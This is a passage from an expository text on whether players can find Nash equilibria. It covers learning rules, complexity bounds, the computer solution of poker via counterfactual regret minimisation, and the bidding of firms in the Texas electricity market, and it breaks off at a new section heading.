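Perhaps players reach only an approximate equilibrium, and that is all an economist needs. In 2009 Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou thought that a fast method for finding equilibria with arbitrarily small errors would largely remove the worry. Aviad Rubinstein's later result, described in the previous section, rules out such a method if the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD is true. It leaves open whether a fast method exists for medium-sized errors, which may be the ones that matter for people. The economist Andrew McLennan says in Quanta Magazine's *In Game Theory, No Clear Path to Equilibrium* that economists know people often do not play at equilibrium, but have no theoretical structure for asking how precise economics can be. Without one, it is hard to say whether an error of 0.1 would spoil a prediction.

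Two players' strategies may be far from every exact equilibrium even when neither player could gain much by switching to another strategy. An approximate equilibrium is therefore less useful than its name suggests to an economist who wants to know what the players will do, and not just how well they will do.

### Planning alone is hard too

The computer scientist Vladik Kreinovich raises a different objection in *When to Hold 'Em*, a 2018 letter in Communications of the ACM: the same argument would also count against the idea of an optimum. A company that plans its production without competitors faces an optimisation problem, and optimisation is in general NP-hard. Researchers respond by looking for clever methods for their particular problems, not by giving up on the idea of an optimum. Kreinovich agrees that competitors do not always play a Nash equilibrium, but he denies that intractability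 forces anyone to abandon the concept.

This argument is a convincing defence of research on equilibria, but a much weaker defence of equilibrium as a prediction. If finding the most profitable plan is intractable, we should not assume that the company has found it either, a conclusion Simon would have readily accepted.

A company that misses the best plan by one percent loses one percent of its profit, and the best plan stays the same. But in a game, one player's mistake changes what is best for everyone else, and their responses change what is best for the first player. Aviad Rubinstein pointed out to Communications of the ACM that selfish players are trying to maximise their own payoffs, not to find an equilibrium. They reach an equilibrium only if all of them succeed at once.

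### Learning from past play

Players who meet repeatedly do not have to solve the game in advance. Nash suggested that they might learn how their opponents behave, and economists have since studied many rules for doing so.

The oldest is fictitious play. Each player counts the opponent's past moves and treats their proportions as the opponent's mixed strategy. If Column has played move j in a fraction yⱼ of the rounds so far, and A(i, j) is Row's payoff from playing i against j, then Row chooses the i that maximizes the sum of A(i, j)yⱼ over all j. In matching pennies, the players go through long runs of heads and tails, but each side's proportions approach one half. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the proportions converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game.

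They need not converge in other games, as Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964. His example is in effect rock-paper-scissors in which a win pays 1 and a loss or draw pays 0. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. Suppose that Row starts with rock and Column with scissors, and that a player who is indifferent repeats the last move. Column sees rock and changes to paper. After two rounds of rock against paper, Row changes to scissors. Four rounds later Column changes to rock, and seven rounds after that Row changes to paper. The next runs last 12, 19 and 29 rounds, and eventually each is nearly one and a half times as long as the one before. Each run is long enough to shift the overall proportions of moves, so they never converge.

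The players earn more in the cycle than they would at the equilibrium. Every round in the cycle has a winner, so together they earn 1 per round. At the equilibrium a third of the rounds are draws, so together they would average only 2/3.

Learning rules based on regret have better guarantees. For any two moves a and b, a player's regret is the average amount per round that they would have gained by playing b every time they played a. Under a rule due to Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, a player switches from their last move to another with a probability proportional to their regret for not having made that switch in the past. If all players follow the rule, their regrets shrink towards zero.

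Players whose regrets approach zero converge to a correlated equilibrium, the kind that relies on a mediator. The mediator can be thought of as picking a past round at random and telling each player to repeat their move from that round. A player told to play a could gain by playing b only if b would have done better, on average, in the rounds where the player chose a. That average improvement is the player's regret, so when regrets are near zero, a player gains almost nothing by disobeying.

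In Shapley's game, one correlated equilibrium gives equal probability to the six outcomes that have a winner. A player told to play rock knows that the opponent was told to play paper or scissors with equal probability. Rock and scissors would each win half the time and paper would never win, so the player gains nothing by switching. Each player earns 1/2 on average, compared with 1/3 at the Nash equilibrium.

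In zero-sum games, regret-based rules lead to Nash equilibrium, because the average of each player's past play approaches an equilibrium strategy. They are also fast, since the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of strategies. Roughgarden told Communications of the ACM that two players with a million strategies each might need about a hundred rounds. In other games the rules are also fast, but they lead only to a correlated equilibrium, and only in the record of play as a whole. Aviad Rubinstein told Quanta Magazine that the next move a regret-based rule selects is not always a good choice for a rational player in that round.

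### A limit on all learning rules

Some learning rules do reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in every game, by exhaustive search. A player who notices that he or she is doing badly tries something else at random, and this continues until everyone happens to be satisfied at the same time. This could take impractically long in a large game. Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that no learning rule can avoid this wait in general.

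They measured difficulty by how many bits Alice and Bob must exchange before they know an approximate equilibrium, when each has unlimited computing power but knows only his or her own payoffs. Under an *uncoupled* learning rule, a player responds only to his or her own payoffs and to what the others have done. Players can therefore learn about each other's payoffs only by watching moves, and a move chosen from N possibilities carries at most log₂ N bits. If finding an equilibrium requires a great deal of communication, any uncoupled rule must take many rounds to reach one.

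The proof begins with another version of the line-following problem, in which Alice and Bob each hold part of the description of the lines. For each point, Alice has a long table of bits and Bob has the position of the bit that matters, so neither can follow a line without asking the other. As in the PPAD proof, the next step turns the lines into a continuous function, f, with approximate fixed points only near their ends. In the game, Alice picks a point x and Bob picks a point y. Alice gets more the closer x is to y, and Bob gets more the closer y is to f(x). Since Bob does not know f, further payoffs reward both players for announcing the information that the other is missing. At an approximate equilibrium, the announcements are almost always correct, x and y are close together, and both are near a fixed point. Finding the equilibrium therefore means finding the end of a line, which Alice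 and Bob cannot do without exchanging many bits.

Babichenko and Rubinstein found that, for some fixed error ε above zero, two players with N strategies each must exchange at least N^ε bits to find an approximate equilibrium. With n players who each have two actions, they must exchange at least 2^(εn) bits, even if a small fraction of the players may play anything. Unlike the PPAD results, these bounds hold whether or not P equals NP. Göös and Rubinstein later raised the two-player bound to nearly N², according to Roughgarden's lectures *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018). Each player's payoff table has N² entries, so the players can do little better than send each other their whole tables.

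The bound for many players is more damaging than the bound for two. Quanta Magazine gives the example of 100 people who each choose between two restaurants and care about exactly who goes where. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes, and only about 2⁵⁹ seconds have passed since the Big Bang. If there are only two players and each has N = 1,000 actions, the payoff table has a million entries, and each round reveals at most about 20 bits. Ignoring constants, that suggests roughly 50,000 rounds, which is too many for two firms that set prices once a month but not for two trading programs. A different method also finds an approximate equilibrium, with a large error of about 0.38, after very little communication.

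The theorem does not apply to players who know each other's payoffs, since they have nothing to communicate. They still have to compute the equilibrium, and the PPAD result covers that case. Papadimitriou calls these two findings and Rubinstein's hardness result for approximate equilibria "three strikes" against Nash equilibrium. But each result is about the worst game in a class, so a learning rule could fail in a few strange games and still work in all the others.

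### How often learning fails

In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017) studied typical games rather than worst-case ones. They generated two-player payoff tables at random and held each table fixed while simulated players learned to play the game. They varied the number of moves N and the correlation Γ between the two players' payoffs. At Γ = −1 the game is zero-sum, and at positive values what is good for one player tends to be good for the other.

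Their predictions come from an even simpler process. The players take turns, each making the best reply to the other's last move, until play reaches a pure equilibrium or a cycle. Matching pennies is a cycle of length two, since each player moves twice before play returns to where it began. For Γ = 0, one can count how often cycles occur. If each player has n moves, there are C(n, k)² × k! × (k − 1)! ways to form a cycle of length k, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k moves from n. With two moves each, there are 2⁴ = 16 equally likely arrangements of best replies, and 2 of them contain a cycle of length two. So one in eight random two-by-two games has the same structure as matching pennies.

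Cycles become much more common as games grow. With 30 moves each and uncorrelated payoffs, the outcomes are:

| Best replies contain | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Only pure equilibria | 16% |
| Both pure equilibria and cycles | 48% |
| Only cycles | 36% |

Competition has a similar effect. With just 10 moves and a correlation of −0.7, only 2.7 percent of games have no cycles.

The researchers then tested whether cycles also keep more realistic learners from converging. They simulated six learning rules, including fictitious play, reinforcement learning and a rule in which players try to think one step ahead of their opponents. The main test used 1,000 games with 20 moves each, and every game was started from 100 different points. They measured how cyclic a game is by dividing the number of moves in cycles by that number plus the number of pure equilibria. When they grouped games with the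 same pattern of cycles and equilibria, this measure accounted for more than 75 percent of the variation in how often each rule failed to converge. When learning failed, the players usually did not follow the cycle itself. Their behaviour was often chaotic, and their expectations about each other were wrong even on average.

Computational hardness does not explain these failures, which are most frequent in competitive games. Equilibria are easiest to compute in zero-sum games, the most competitive kind. The conflict with the theorems about zero-sum games is partly a matter of definition. Those theorems concern the average of past play, which can approach an equilibrium while current play keeps moving. For several of the rules, Pangallo and colleagues instead asked whether players' current move probabilities settle down. Still, an economist who predicts that two competitors will be playing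 an equilibrium strategy this month is making a claim about current play, which may keep cycling even when the equilibrium is easy to compute.

It is uncertain whether real games resemble random ones, as Pangallo and colleagues acknowledge. They compare their study with Robert May's work in ecology, which found that large random ecosystems are unstable, so biologists had to explain why so many real ones survive. The games that economists study most, including congestion games and games in which everyone wants to coordinate, contain no cycles. Such games are extremely rare among large random games with uncorrelated or opposed payoffs. Economists may have identified the structures that matter in real life, or they may have chosen the games in which their theory works.

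### What an economist now has to show

Economists have often assumed that players will be at an equilibrium because Nash's theorem guarantees that one exists. The complexity results show that existence alone is no reason to expect equilibrium play, because in some games no group of players could find an equilibrium in a reasonable time, whatever method they used. Players may still reach equilibrium in any particular large game, or even in most of them. Daskalakis suggested to MIT News that professionals have not found the equilibrium of three-player poker, whereas in two-player poker they tend to play close to one. That pattern fits his argument, but a theorem about a whole class of games does not prove that three-player poker is hard, and many of the professionals had learned their two-player strategies from books based on game theory.

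The computer scientist Noam Nisan told Quanta Magazine that computational hardness shifts the burden of proof. If you claim that players will easily find an equilibrium of your game, he said, "it's on you to provide the argument why it would be." Such arguments are often available. If a hundred commuters choose between two roads and care only about how many others are on each, a few numbers describe everyone's preferences, and approximate equilibria are easy to compute. Equilibria are also easy to compute in two-player zero-sum games. Without such an argument, an economist can use correlated equilibrium, which simple learning rules reach but which gives a less definite prediction. Nisan expects such cases to become more common, because people had a long time to adapt to the games of ordinary social life, while dating sites and online stock trading put them in new games that nobody chose for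 their easily found equilibria.

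## Are computed equilibrium strategies useful in large games?

An adviser can defend full rationality without claiming that a player's opponent is rational. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the player at least a fixed average payoff, called the value of the game, against any opponent. Computing such a strategy for a large game with hidden information looked hopeless in the 1990s, and researchers used poker to find out how far they could get.

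### What an equilibrium strategy guarantees

The guarantee has a short proof. Suppose Row and Column are at an equilibrium in which Row gets v on average. If Column had a strategy that held Row below v, Column would gain by switching to it, because whatever Row loses Column wins, and so the original pair would not be an equilibrium. Row therefore gets at least v whatever Column does.

Row does not have to guess which equilibrium Column has in mind, since all of them give Row the same value. Row also does not need to keep its strategy secret. Koller and Pfeffer, in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*, point out that this matters especially for computer programs, because an opponent may be able to read the code or work out the strategy by testing it many times.

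The proof fails with three players. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each show heads or tails. If one of them differs from the other two, that player pays each of the others a dollar, and if all three match, nobody pays. Everyone tossing a fair coin is an equilibrium, and each player then breaks even on average. But if Bob and Carol both show heads every time while Ann goes on tossing, Ann is the odd one out in half the rounds and loses a dollar a round on average. Bob and Carol could do this without conspiring against her, because all three showing heads is another equilibrium and they may have expected that one.

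Two players with shared interests have the same problem. If two friends, Ann and Bob, want to meet at one of two railway stations, there is an equilibrium for each station, in which both go there. If Ann follows one equilibrium and Bob follows the other, they don't meet, and Ann gains nothing from her strategy.

### Listing sequences instead of plans

A small poker game shows why computing an equilibrium from a payoff table is difficult and how to avoid the difficulty. Ann holds a 1, a 3 or a 5 and Bob holds a 2 or a 4, with all six deals equally likely. Each puts a dollar in the pot. Ann looks at her card and either passes or bets another dollar. If she passes, the higher card wins the pot. If she bets, Bob can fold and lose his first dollar, or call by matching the bet, and then the higher card wins.

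A complete plan for Ann covers three cards with two options each, so she has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 pure strategies. Bob has 2 × 2 = 4. The payoff table is 8 by 4, and every extra card for Ann would double the number of rows.

In 1994 Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel published a method that lists sequences instead of complete plans. I. V. Romanovskii had found the idea in the 1960s, but few people knew of it. A sequence contains one player's moves along a single path through the game tree, leaving out the deal and the opponent's moves. Ann has seven: the empty sequence, before she has moved, and a bet or a pass with each card. Bob has five. In the 1994 paper's example, an 8 by 4 payoff table becomes a 7 by 5 matrix.

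Each cell of the new matrix contains Ann's payoff at the endings reached by a pair of sequences, weighted by the probability of the deal. Here the weights are all one sixth, so multiplying everything by six gives whole numbers. Blank cells are zeros and correspond to pairs of sequences that never end a game together.

| | Bob: no move | Call with 2 | Fold with 2 | Call with 4 | Fold with 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
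| **Ann: no move** | | | | | |
| **Pass with 1** | −2 | | | | |
| **Bet with 1** | | −2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| **Pass with 3** | 0 | | | | |
| **Bet with 3** | | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| **Pass with 5** | 2 | | | | |
| **Bet with 5** | | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The variables are the sequences' realisation weights. A sequence's weight is the product of the probabilities with which the player makes the moves in it. In a longer game, if Ann passes with probability 0.6 and would then bet in the next round with probability 0.5, the sequence "pass, bet" has weight 0.3. Three rules make a set of weights into a valid strategy:

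1. The empty sequence has weight 1.
2. No weight is negative.
3. At each decision point, the weights of the continuations add up to the weight of the sequence that leads there. For example, "pass, bet" and "pass, pass" together must weigh as much as "pass".

These rules are all linear, and dividing one weight by another gives the probability of each move. The third rule requires perfect recall, because a player who forgot earlier moves could reach the same decision point by two different sequences, and the continuations' weights would then have no single total to match.

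Ann's expected payoff is the sum, over all cells, of the entry times her weight times Bob's. For any fixed strategy of Bob's it is linear in her weights, so linear programming can find her best guarantee. Write b₁, b₃ and b₅ for the weights of her bets with each card. Let v₂ be the total she can count on from hands in which she bets and Bob holds the 2, and v₄ the same for the 4. Ann maximises

−2(1 − b₁) + 2(1 − b₅) + v₂ + v₄

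subject to

- v₂ ≤ −2b₁ + 2b₃ + 2b₅, in case Bob calls with the 2
- v₂ ≤ b₁ + b₃ + b₅, in case he folds it
- v₄ ≤ −2b₁ − 2b₃ + 2b₅, in case he calls with the 4
- v₄ ≤ b₁ + b₃ + b₅, in case he folds it

with every b between 0 and 1. The first two terms of the sum come from hands in which she passes, and the constraints let Bob pick whichever reply is worse for her. The solution is b₁ = 1/3, b₃ = 0 and b₅ = 1, which gives a total of 4/3. Dividing by six to undo the earlier multiplication, Ann wins 2/9 of a dollar, or about 22 cents, per game. She always bets with the 5, never with the 3, and bluffs with the 1 a third of the time.

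Koller and Pfeffer built the method into a program called Gala and found the same pattern in a game with eight cards and one more round of betting. The first player bets often with the lowest card, less often with the next lowest, never with the middle ones, and often with the highest. The linear program that produces this bluffing contains only the rules of the game, although people tend to think of bluffing as psychological.

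In that family of games with n cards, one player has 3ⁿ pure strategies and the other has 4ⁿ, while each has 4n + 1 sequences. With eight cards, the payoff table would have about 430 million cells and the sequence matrix would have 1,089. A ninth card multiplies the size of the payoff table by twelve but adds only four sequences for each player. The gap grows exponentially because a pure strategy specifies a choice at every decision point, so the possibilities multiply. A sequence includes only the choices along a single path, so there can be no more sequences than there are points in the tree.

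### The forecast about poker

This made it possible to solve larger games. Once Gala had set up the matrix, solving even the largest of the poker games in the 1995 experiments took less than ten seconds. Two years later, *Representations and Solutions for Game-Theoretic Problems* (Koller and Pfeffer, 1997) reported solving poker games with up to 140,000 nodes, or points in the game tree. But *Koller and Pfeffer's work* (Pena, 1999) reproduces a passage in which they give the example of five-card draw, which has more than 10²⁵ nodes. They wrote that they were nowhere close to solving full-scale poker and that "it is unlikely that we will ever be able to do so."

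They had already suggested that grouping similar deals together and solving the simplified game could still produce useful strategies. In the following decade, programs built on these simplified games became good enough to compete. Solving a real game without simplifying it also required a method that used less memory than efficient linear programming methods, whose memory use grows with the square of the number of decision points.

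### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Martin Zinkevich and three colleagues published such a method, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in 2007. A program plays the game against itself over many rounds. For each option at each decision point, it keeps a running total of regret, meaning how much more that option would have earned than what the player did there. In the next round, the player chooses among the options with positive totals, each with probability proportional to its total.

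Ann's decision with the 1 in the small poker game shows how this works. If she bets, she loses two dollars when Bob calls and wins one when he folds. If she passes, she always loses one. All players start by choosing each action with equal probability, so betting earns −0.50 on average and her even mix of betting and passing earns −0.75. Betting therefore has a regret of 0.25 and passing has a regret of −0.25. Only betting has a positive total regret, so she always bets in round two. The same calculation leads Bob to always call by then.

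| Round | Ann bets with the 1 | Bob calls | Payoff from betting | Payoff from passing | Total regret, betting | Total regret, passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | −0.50 | −1.00 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | −2.00 | −1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 25% | 100% | −2.00 | −1.00 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | −2.00 | −1.00 | −1.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0% | 56% | −0.67 | −1.00 | −1.17 | 1.00 |

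In round five Bob folds the 2 most of the time, because Ann has stopped bluffing. Bluffing is now better than passing again, so her total for betting starts to recover. She keeps shifting between bluffing and passing, but her average play over all rounds approaches the equilibrium, in which she bluffs one time in three.

"Counterfactual" refers to how the program weights these payoffs. It weights Bob's regrets after a bet by how often the deal and Ann's play would bring him to that decision. His own earlier moves, if he had any, would not reduce the weight, so a player also learns what to do in situations that he or she currently avoids. Zinkevich and his colleagues proved that if regret stays small at every decision point, it also stays small for complete plans. The program therefore does not have to list the plans, and its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of decision points.

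Plain CFR can be slow. Ann's total for bluffing is −1.50 after round four, so bluffing has to do well for several rounds before the total becomes positive and she tries it again. Oskari Tammelin proposed a variant called CFR+, which resets every negative total to zero so that one good round is enough to bring an option back.

### The solution of limit hold'em

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards and shares five others with the table, and a round of betting follows each stage of the deal. "Heads-up" means two players, and "limit" means the rules fix the bet sizes and the number of raises. Heads-up limit hold'em is the smallest form of poker that people play competitively. In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that CFR+ had essentially solved it.

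The game has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, or 1.38 × 10¹³ after merging situations that differ only by symmetry. The largest game solved before it was several hundred times smaller. Storing the regrets and the strategy uncompressed would have taken 262 terabytes, and compression reduced this to under 11. A cluster of 200 computers with 24 cores each went through the whole game tree 1,579 times in 68.5 days, equivalent to 900 years on a single core.

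The resulting strategy, called Cepheus, is not an exact equilibrium. Its exploitability is 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand) per game. To decide whether that was small enough, Bowling and colleagues imagined an opponent who knows the perfect reply to Cepheus and plays 200 games an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years. Even after those 61 million or so games, this opponent would have about a one-in-twenty chance of being behind through bad luck.

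Koller and Pfeffer's forecast therefore turned out to be wrong, eighteen years later, for a game that people play for money. But limit hold'em has about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible states, far fewer than the nodes in their example of five-card draw.

Nobody can memorise Cepheus's eleven terabytes of strategy, but players can still learn from it. Experts had disagreed about whether the dealer should ever open by calling instead of raising, and Cepheus does so only 0.06 percent of the time. As the non-dealer, it plays many hands that most people would fold. Another equilibrium strategy might play some of these hands differently. But the value of the game is the same in every equilibrium, and the dealer wins on average between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per game.

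### Cepheus against programs and people

Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, an extended version of the paper, report how Cepheus did against older programs. They could also calculate how much each of those programs would lose to an opponent who knew its strategy perfectly. The losses are in thousandths of a big blind per game:

| Program | Loss to a perfect reply | Loss to Cepheus |
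|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Cepheus won money from all of them, but less than a tenth of what was available from the first four. An equilibrium strategy is defensive, so it does not search for an opponent's weaknesses and profits only when the opponent happens to make a move that is bad against it.

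The small poker game is an extreme case. With Ann's equilibrium strategy, Bob loses an average of 22 cents a game however often he calls. If he always folds, Ann could win a dollar every game by always betting, but if he noticed and called every bet, her average winnings would fall to zero.

Hold'em has many more ways to make mistakes, and people make them. After 2015 anyone could play Cepheus online, and 821 visitors played at least 500 games. To separate skill from luck, Bowling and colleagues ranked these visitors on half of their games and measured their results on the other half. The bottom fifth lost 225 thousandths of a big blind per game, and the top fifth lost 87. By comparison, a professional hopes to win about 50 from a weaker opponent. Cepheus was therefore very profitable against ordinary players, even though it does not try to exploit its opponents.

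The column of perfect replies also shows that a program's worst case may matter little in practice. Polaris narrowly beat professional players in 2008, although a perfect opponent could have won 235 from it, several times what a professional hopes for. The professionals evidently did not find that reply. A strategy far from equilibrium can therefore still be useful to an adviser, but the reason may be that the opponents are limited, as critics of full rationality say players in general are.

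Some designers have therefore given up the guarantee in return for higher winnings. *Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (2025), for instance, is about poker programs that aim for profit instead of equilibrium.

### Larger games

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount they have, so the two-player game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many for any computer to go through. *PokerSkill* (2026) recounts that two programs, DeepStack and Libratus, still reached superhuman level by combining CFR with further calculation during play. They look only a limited distance ahead or recompute the part of the game that the players have reached.

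Recomputing part of a game is easy in chess, where the best move depends only on the position. In poker, whether Bob should call a bet depends on how often Ann would have bet with other cards. A program that solves the rest of a hand in isolation can therefore produce a strategy that an opponent could exploit by steering play into that part of the game. "Safe" methods for two-player games add constraints that prevent this, and *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026) addresses the same problem for games with more players.

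Poker programs have continued to improve. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), from a company that sells poker training, describes a program that combines equilibrium-finding algorithms with a neural network and computes its strategy as it plays. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 computer championship, by 19.4 big blinds per hundred hands over 150,000 hands. A strong professional typically wins about 5 per hundred. *PokerSkill* still treats it as the state of the art in 2026.

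In 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm extended the approach to six-player no-limit hold'em with Pluribus. It beat professionals, although *SpinGPT* (2025) notes that one top professional finished roughly even. Sandholm's speaker biography at AMMCS, an applied mathematics conference, calls this the first superhuman result in any game beyond two-player zero-sum games. Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself with a form of CFR. With six players, this method isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and playing an equilibrium strategy wouldn't guarantee that Pluribus avoids losing on average.

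Six-player poker probably suits this approach better than most games with many players. The rules forbid players to cooperate, and in most hands all but two or three players fold early, which leaves something close to a two-player zero-sum game.

*Learning to Play* (2026) describes how self-play produced world-champion play in 2016 at Go, a game with no hidden information. Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the ranks of their opponent's pieces, has so much hidden information that expensive industrial projects failed at it for years. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduced Ataraxos, which beat the most decorated Stratego player in history by a large margin and used far less computing power and data than earlier attempts. The same techniques produced the strongest programs yet for dou dizhu, a three-player card game, and Hanabi, a cooperative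 game.

The computation needed to train such programs has since fallen further. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for a fast strategy game in which players see only part of the map. Training took seven days on four graphics processors. The program beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

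This program learned by trial and error against itself, with only wins and losses as a signal. Its record shows that it plays better than people do, but not how far it is from an equilibrium, because doing well against the best available opponents is much weaker evidence than a calculation of exploitability. For example, the old poker program Hyperborean 2009 lost less to Cepheus than its predecessor had, even though exploitability had risen from 267 to 441 between the two versions.

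### Playing badly after an opponent's mistake

Some exact equilibrium strategies also include clearly bad moves. Suppose Bob can stop or continue. If he stops, nobody pays anything. If he continues, Ann chooses whether he pays her ten dollars or one. Bob should stop, so the value of the game is zero. The plan "if he continues, take one dollar" still guarantees Ann at least zero, so it is an equilibrium strategy, and a linear program may well return it. But if Bob continues by mistake, Ann gets one dollar when she could have had ten.

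Many situations in a large game arise only after a player makes a mistake, and against human opponents they arise constantly. The usual remedy is to solve a slightly different game in which each player must make every possible move with at least a tiny probability. Ann must then plan for Bob's mistake, so she takes the ten dollars. In two-player zero-sum games this makes the computation only slightly harder, but Ann still does not look for the mistakes that Bob in particular tends to make.

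### From poker to games with mixed interests

The success in poker refutes one popular form of the argument against full rationality, that a game with trillions of decision points is too large for anyone to play by the theory. But heads-up poker is zero-sum, so solving it does not change the fact that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete in games where the players' interests are partly opposed and partly shared.

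An adviser in such a game also faces the problem of the two railway stations. Suppose a company asks how to set prices against a single competitor, and a computer finds an equilibrium of their game. If the competitor is following a different equilibrium, or none, the recommended prices are not guaranteed to do well, and they may do worse than a rule based on what the competitor charged last month. The same difficulty arises in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, where two copies of one program can develop shared signals that a new human partner may not understand.

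Outside recreational games, Bowling and colleagues mention mostly security applications, such as scheduling airport checkpoints, air marshals and coast guard patrols. A smuggler and a patrol want nearly opposite things, so a random schedule drawn from an equilibrium strategy gives the patrol protection close to Ann's in the small poker game.

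## Do large institutions behave like fully rational players?

In many of the large games economists study, the players are organisations. A power company can hire traders with doctorates, buy forecasting software and review yesterday's results before it bids again. Defenders of full rationality therefore argue that a large firm, government or army comes close to being fully rational, even if no individual does.

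There are good reasons to expect large institutions to behave like fully rational players. An organisation can divide a calculation among specialists, and it has a strong motive to do so when large sums depend on the result. If it plays the same game thousands of times, it can notice and correct its mistakes. Competitors may drive out or buy firms that don't correct theirs. None of this overcomes the hardness results, but it could bring organisations close to a best reply in the games they actually face.

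There are also reasons to doubt it. Organisations rely on routines, which save thought but can outlast the conditions they suited. The manager who makes a decision may earn rewards for something other than profit. Disagreement inside an organisation is a deeper problem, because it can arise even if every member is fully rational. Suppose three directors must decide whether their company should enter a market, wait, or buy a rival:

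| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Director 1** | Enter | Wait | Buy |
| **Director 2** | Wait | Buy | Enter |
| **Director 3** | Buy | Enter | Wait |

Suppose a company's three decision-makers are choosing between entering a market, waiting, and buying. Two prefer entering to waiting, two prefer waiting to buying, and two prefer buying to entering. If the majority decides, every option loses to another, so the company has no best option for its experts to calculate.

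### Bidding for electricity in Texas

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a firm is making the best choice, because they don't know its costs. Electricity is an exception, since fuel prices and the efficiency of power plants are largely public. Texas opened a wholesale electricity market in 2001. Firms sell most of their power in advance by contract, and an hourly auction covers the remaining 2 to 5 percent. Each firm submits a schedule with up to 40 steps, stating how much it will supply at each price. The grid operator then sets a single price at which supply meets demand.

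A firm's best bid schedule sets price minus marginal cost equal to (S − Q)/m, where S is the amount supplied, Q is the amount under contract and m is the sales lost per dollar added to the price. Suppose a firm can produce another megawatt-hour for $30, is selling 100 megawatt-hours more than its contracts require, and would lose 50 megawatt-hours of sales for every dollar it added to the price. It should charge $32, because another dollar would bring in $100 more on the 100 megawatt-hours but lose 50 sales that each earn $2, which is also $100. A firm that produces less than it owes is a buyer, so it should bid below marginal cost to push the price down.

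Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, compared firms' schedules with the best reply to what their rivals actually bid. They looked at one early-evening auction each weekday from September 2001 to January 2003. On their scale, a firm scores 0 percent if it earns no more than it would by staying out of the auction, and 100 percent if it earns the maximum. These are some of the results:

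| Firm | Average sales under best bids (megawatts) | Share of possible profit earned |
|---|---|---|
| Reliant | 507 | 79% |
| TXU | 441 | 39% |
| Calpine | 408 | 37% |
| Guadalupe Power Partners | 396 | 6% |
| Central Power and Light | 352 | 8% |
| City of San Antonio | 266 | 23% |
| City of Bryan | 56 | 45% |
| Brownsville | 42 | 50% |

Firms with more to sell scored higher on average, by about five points for each additional 100 megawatts. But TXU, which owned more generating capacity than Reliant, earned half as large a share of its possible profit as Reliant did, and scored lower than two small city utilities.

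Most of the low scorers mistakenly asked for too high a price. In one auction, Guadalupe had a plant that could produce more power for $28 per megawatt-hour, but it offered no extra power until the price reached $33. Firms like this missed sales that would have made them money.

Computational hardness doesn't explain the firms' low scores. Hortaçsu and Puller tested a simple rule in which a firm assumes its rivals will repeat their bids from three days earlier and chooses the best reply. Any firm could have followed this rule using public information and its own records, and doing so would have earned an average of $1,193 an hour out of a possible $1,204.

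One explanation is that good bidding wasn't worth the expense. A market participant told Hortaçsu and Puller that even a basic trading desk would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run, and they concluded that it could be sensible for the smaller firms to neglect bidding. *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2019) makes this less convincing. It estimates that firms could gain between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year by bidding well instead of staying out, enough to pay for a trading desk. The estimate may be too high because it extends profits from a busy hour to the whole year.

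### Who does the bidding

The 2019 study covers 12 of the firms in 99 auctions during the market's second year. When the researchers visited some of the companies in 2004, the larger ones had big trading floors, several employees with doctorates and specially written software. At the smaller ones, the staff were mostly experts in running power plants and had little time for the auction. In a presentation of the work, Hortaçsu and colleagues compare two firms. One had about 18,000 megawatts of capacity, and its trader had previously spent five years trading energy. The other had about 500 megawatts, and its trader had spent two years on a trading desk and 22 years in system operations.

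A nuclear plant's two-month shutdown in late 2002 tested whether firms took their rivals into account. With 2,300 megawatts gone, a firm that raised its price would lose fewer sales to competitors, so every firm had a reason to submit a steeper bid schedule. The three largest firms did, but the three smallest did not, even though they adjusted their bids when their own costs changed. The smallest firms seem to have ignored changes at their rivals' plants.

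Neither repetition nor selection corrected this quickly. By the start of the second year, the firms had bid in 8,760 hourly auctions. Hortaçsu and Puller found that scores rose by about ten percentage points a year, and several bidders told the two researchers that they lacked the resources to check their own results. In the later study, Hortaçsu and colleagues found almost no learning over six months. Only one of the firms they studied had been sold by 2005.

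Reliant's bidding supports the argument from institutions, and Hortaçsu and Puller call the behaviour of firms with large stakes a comfort for economic theory. But Reliant came close to a best reply to rivals who were bidding badly. A market can therefore include an almost fully rational player without being near an equilibrium, and an economist who assumed that every firm was like Reliant would predict the wrong outcome. In the auctions with complete data, producing the power cost 27 percent more than necessary. Hortaçsu and Puller attribute 81 percent of this waste to the firms they classed as nonstrategic and 19 percent to skilled firms using their market power. These figures are rough because they had complete data for only 62 of 220 auctions, mostly from the first six months.

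### Entering the telephone business

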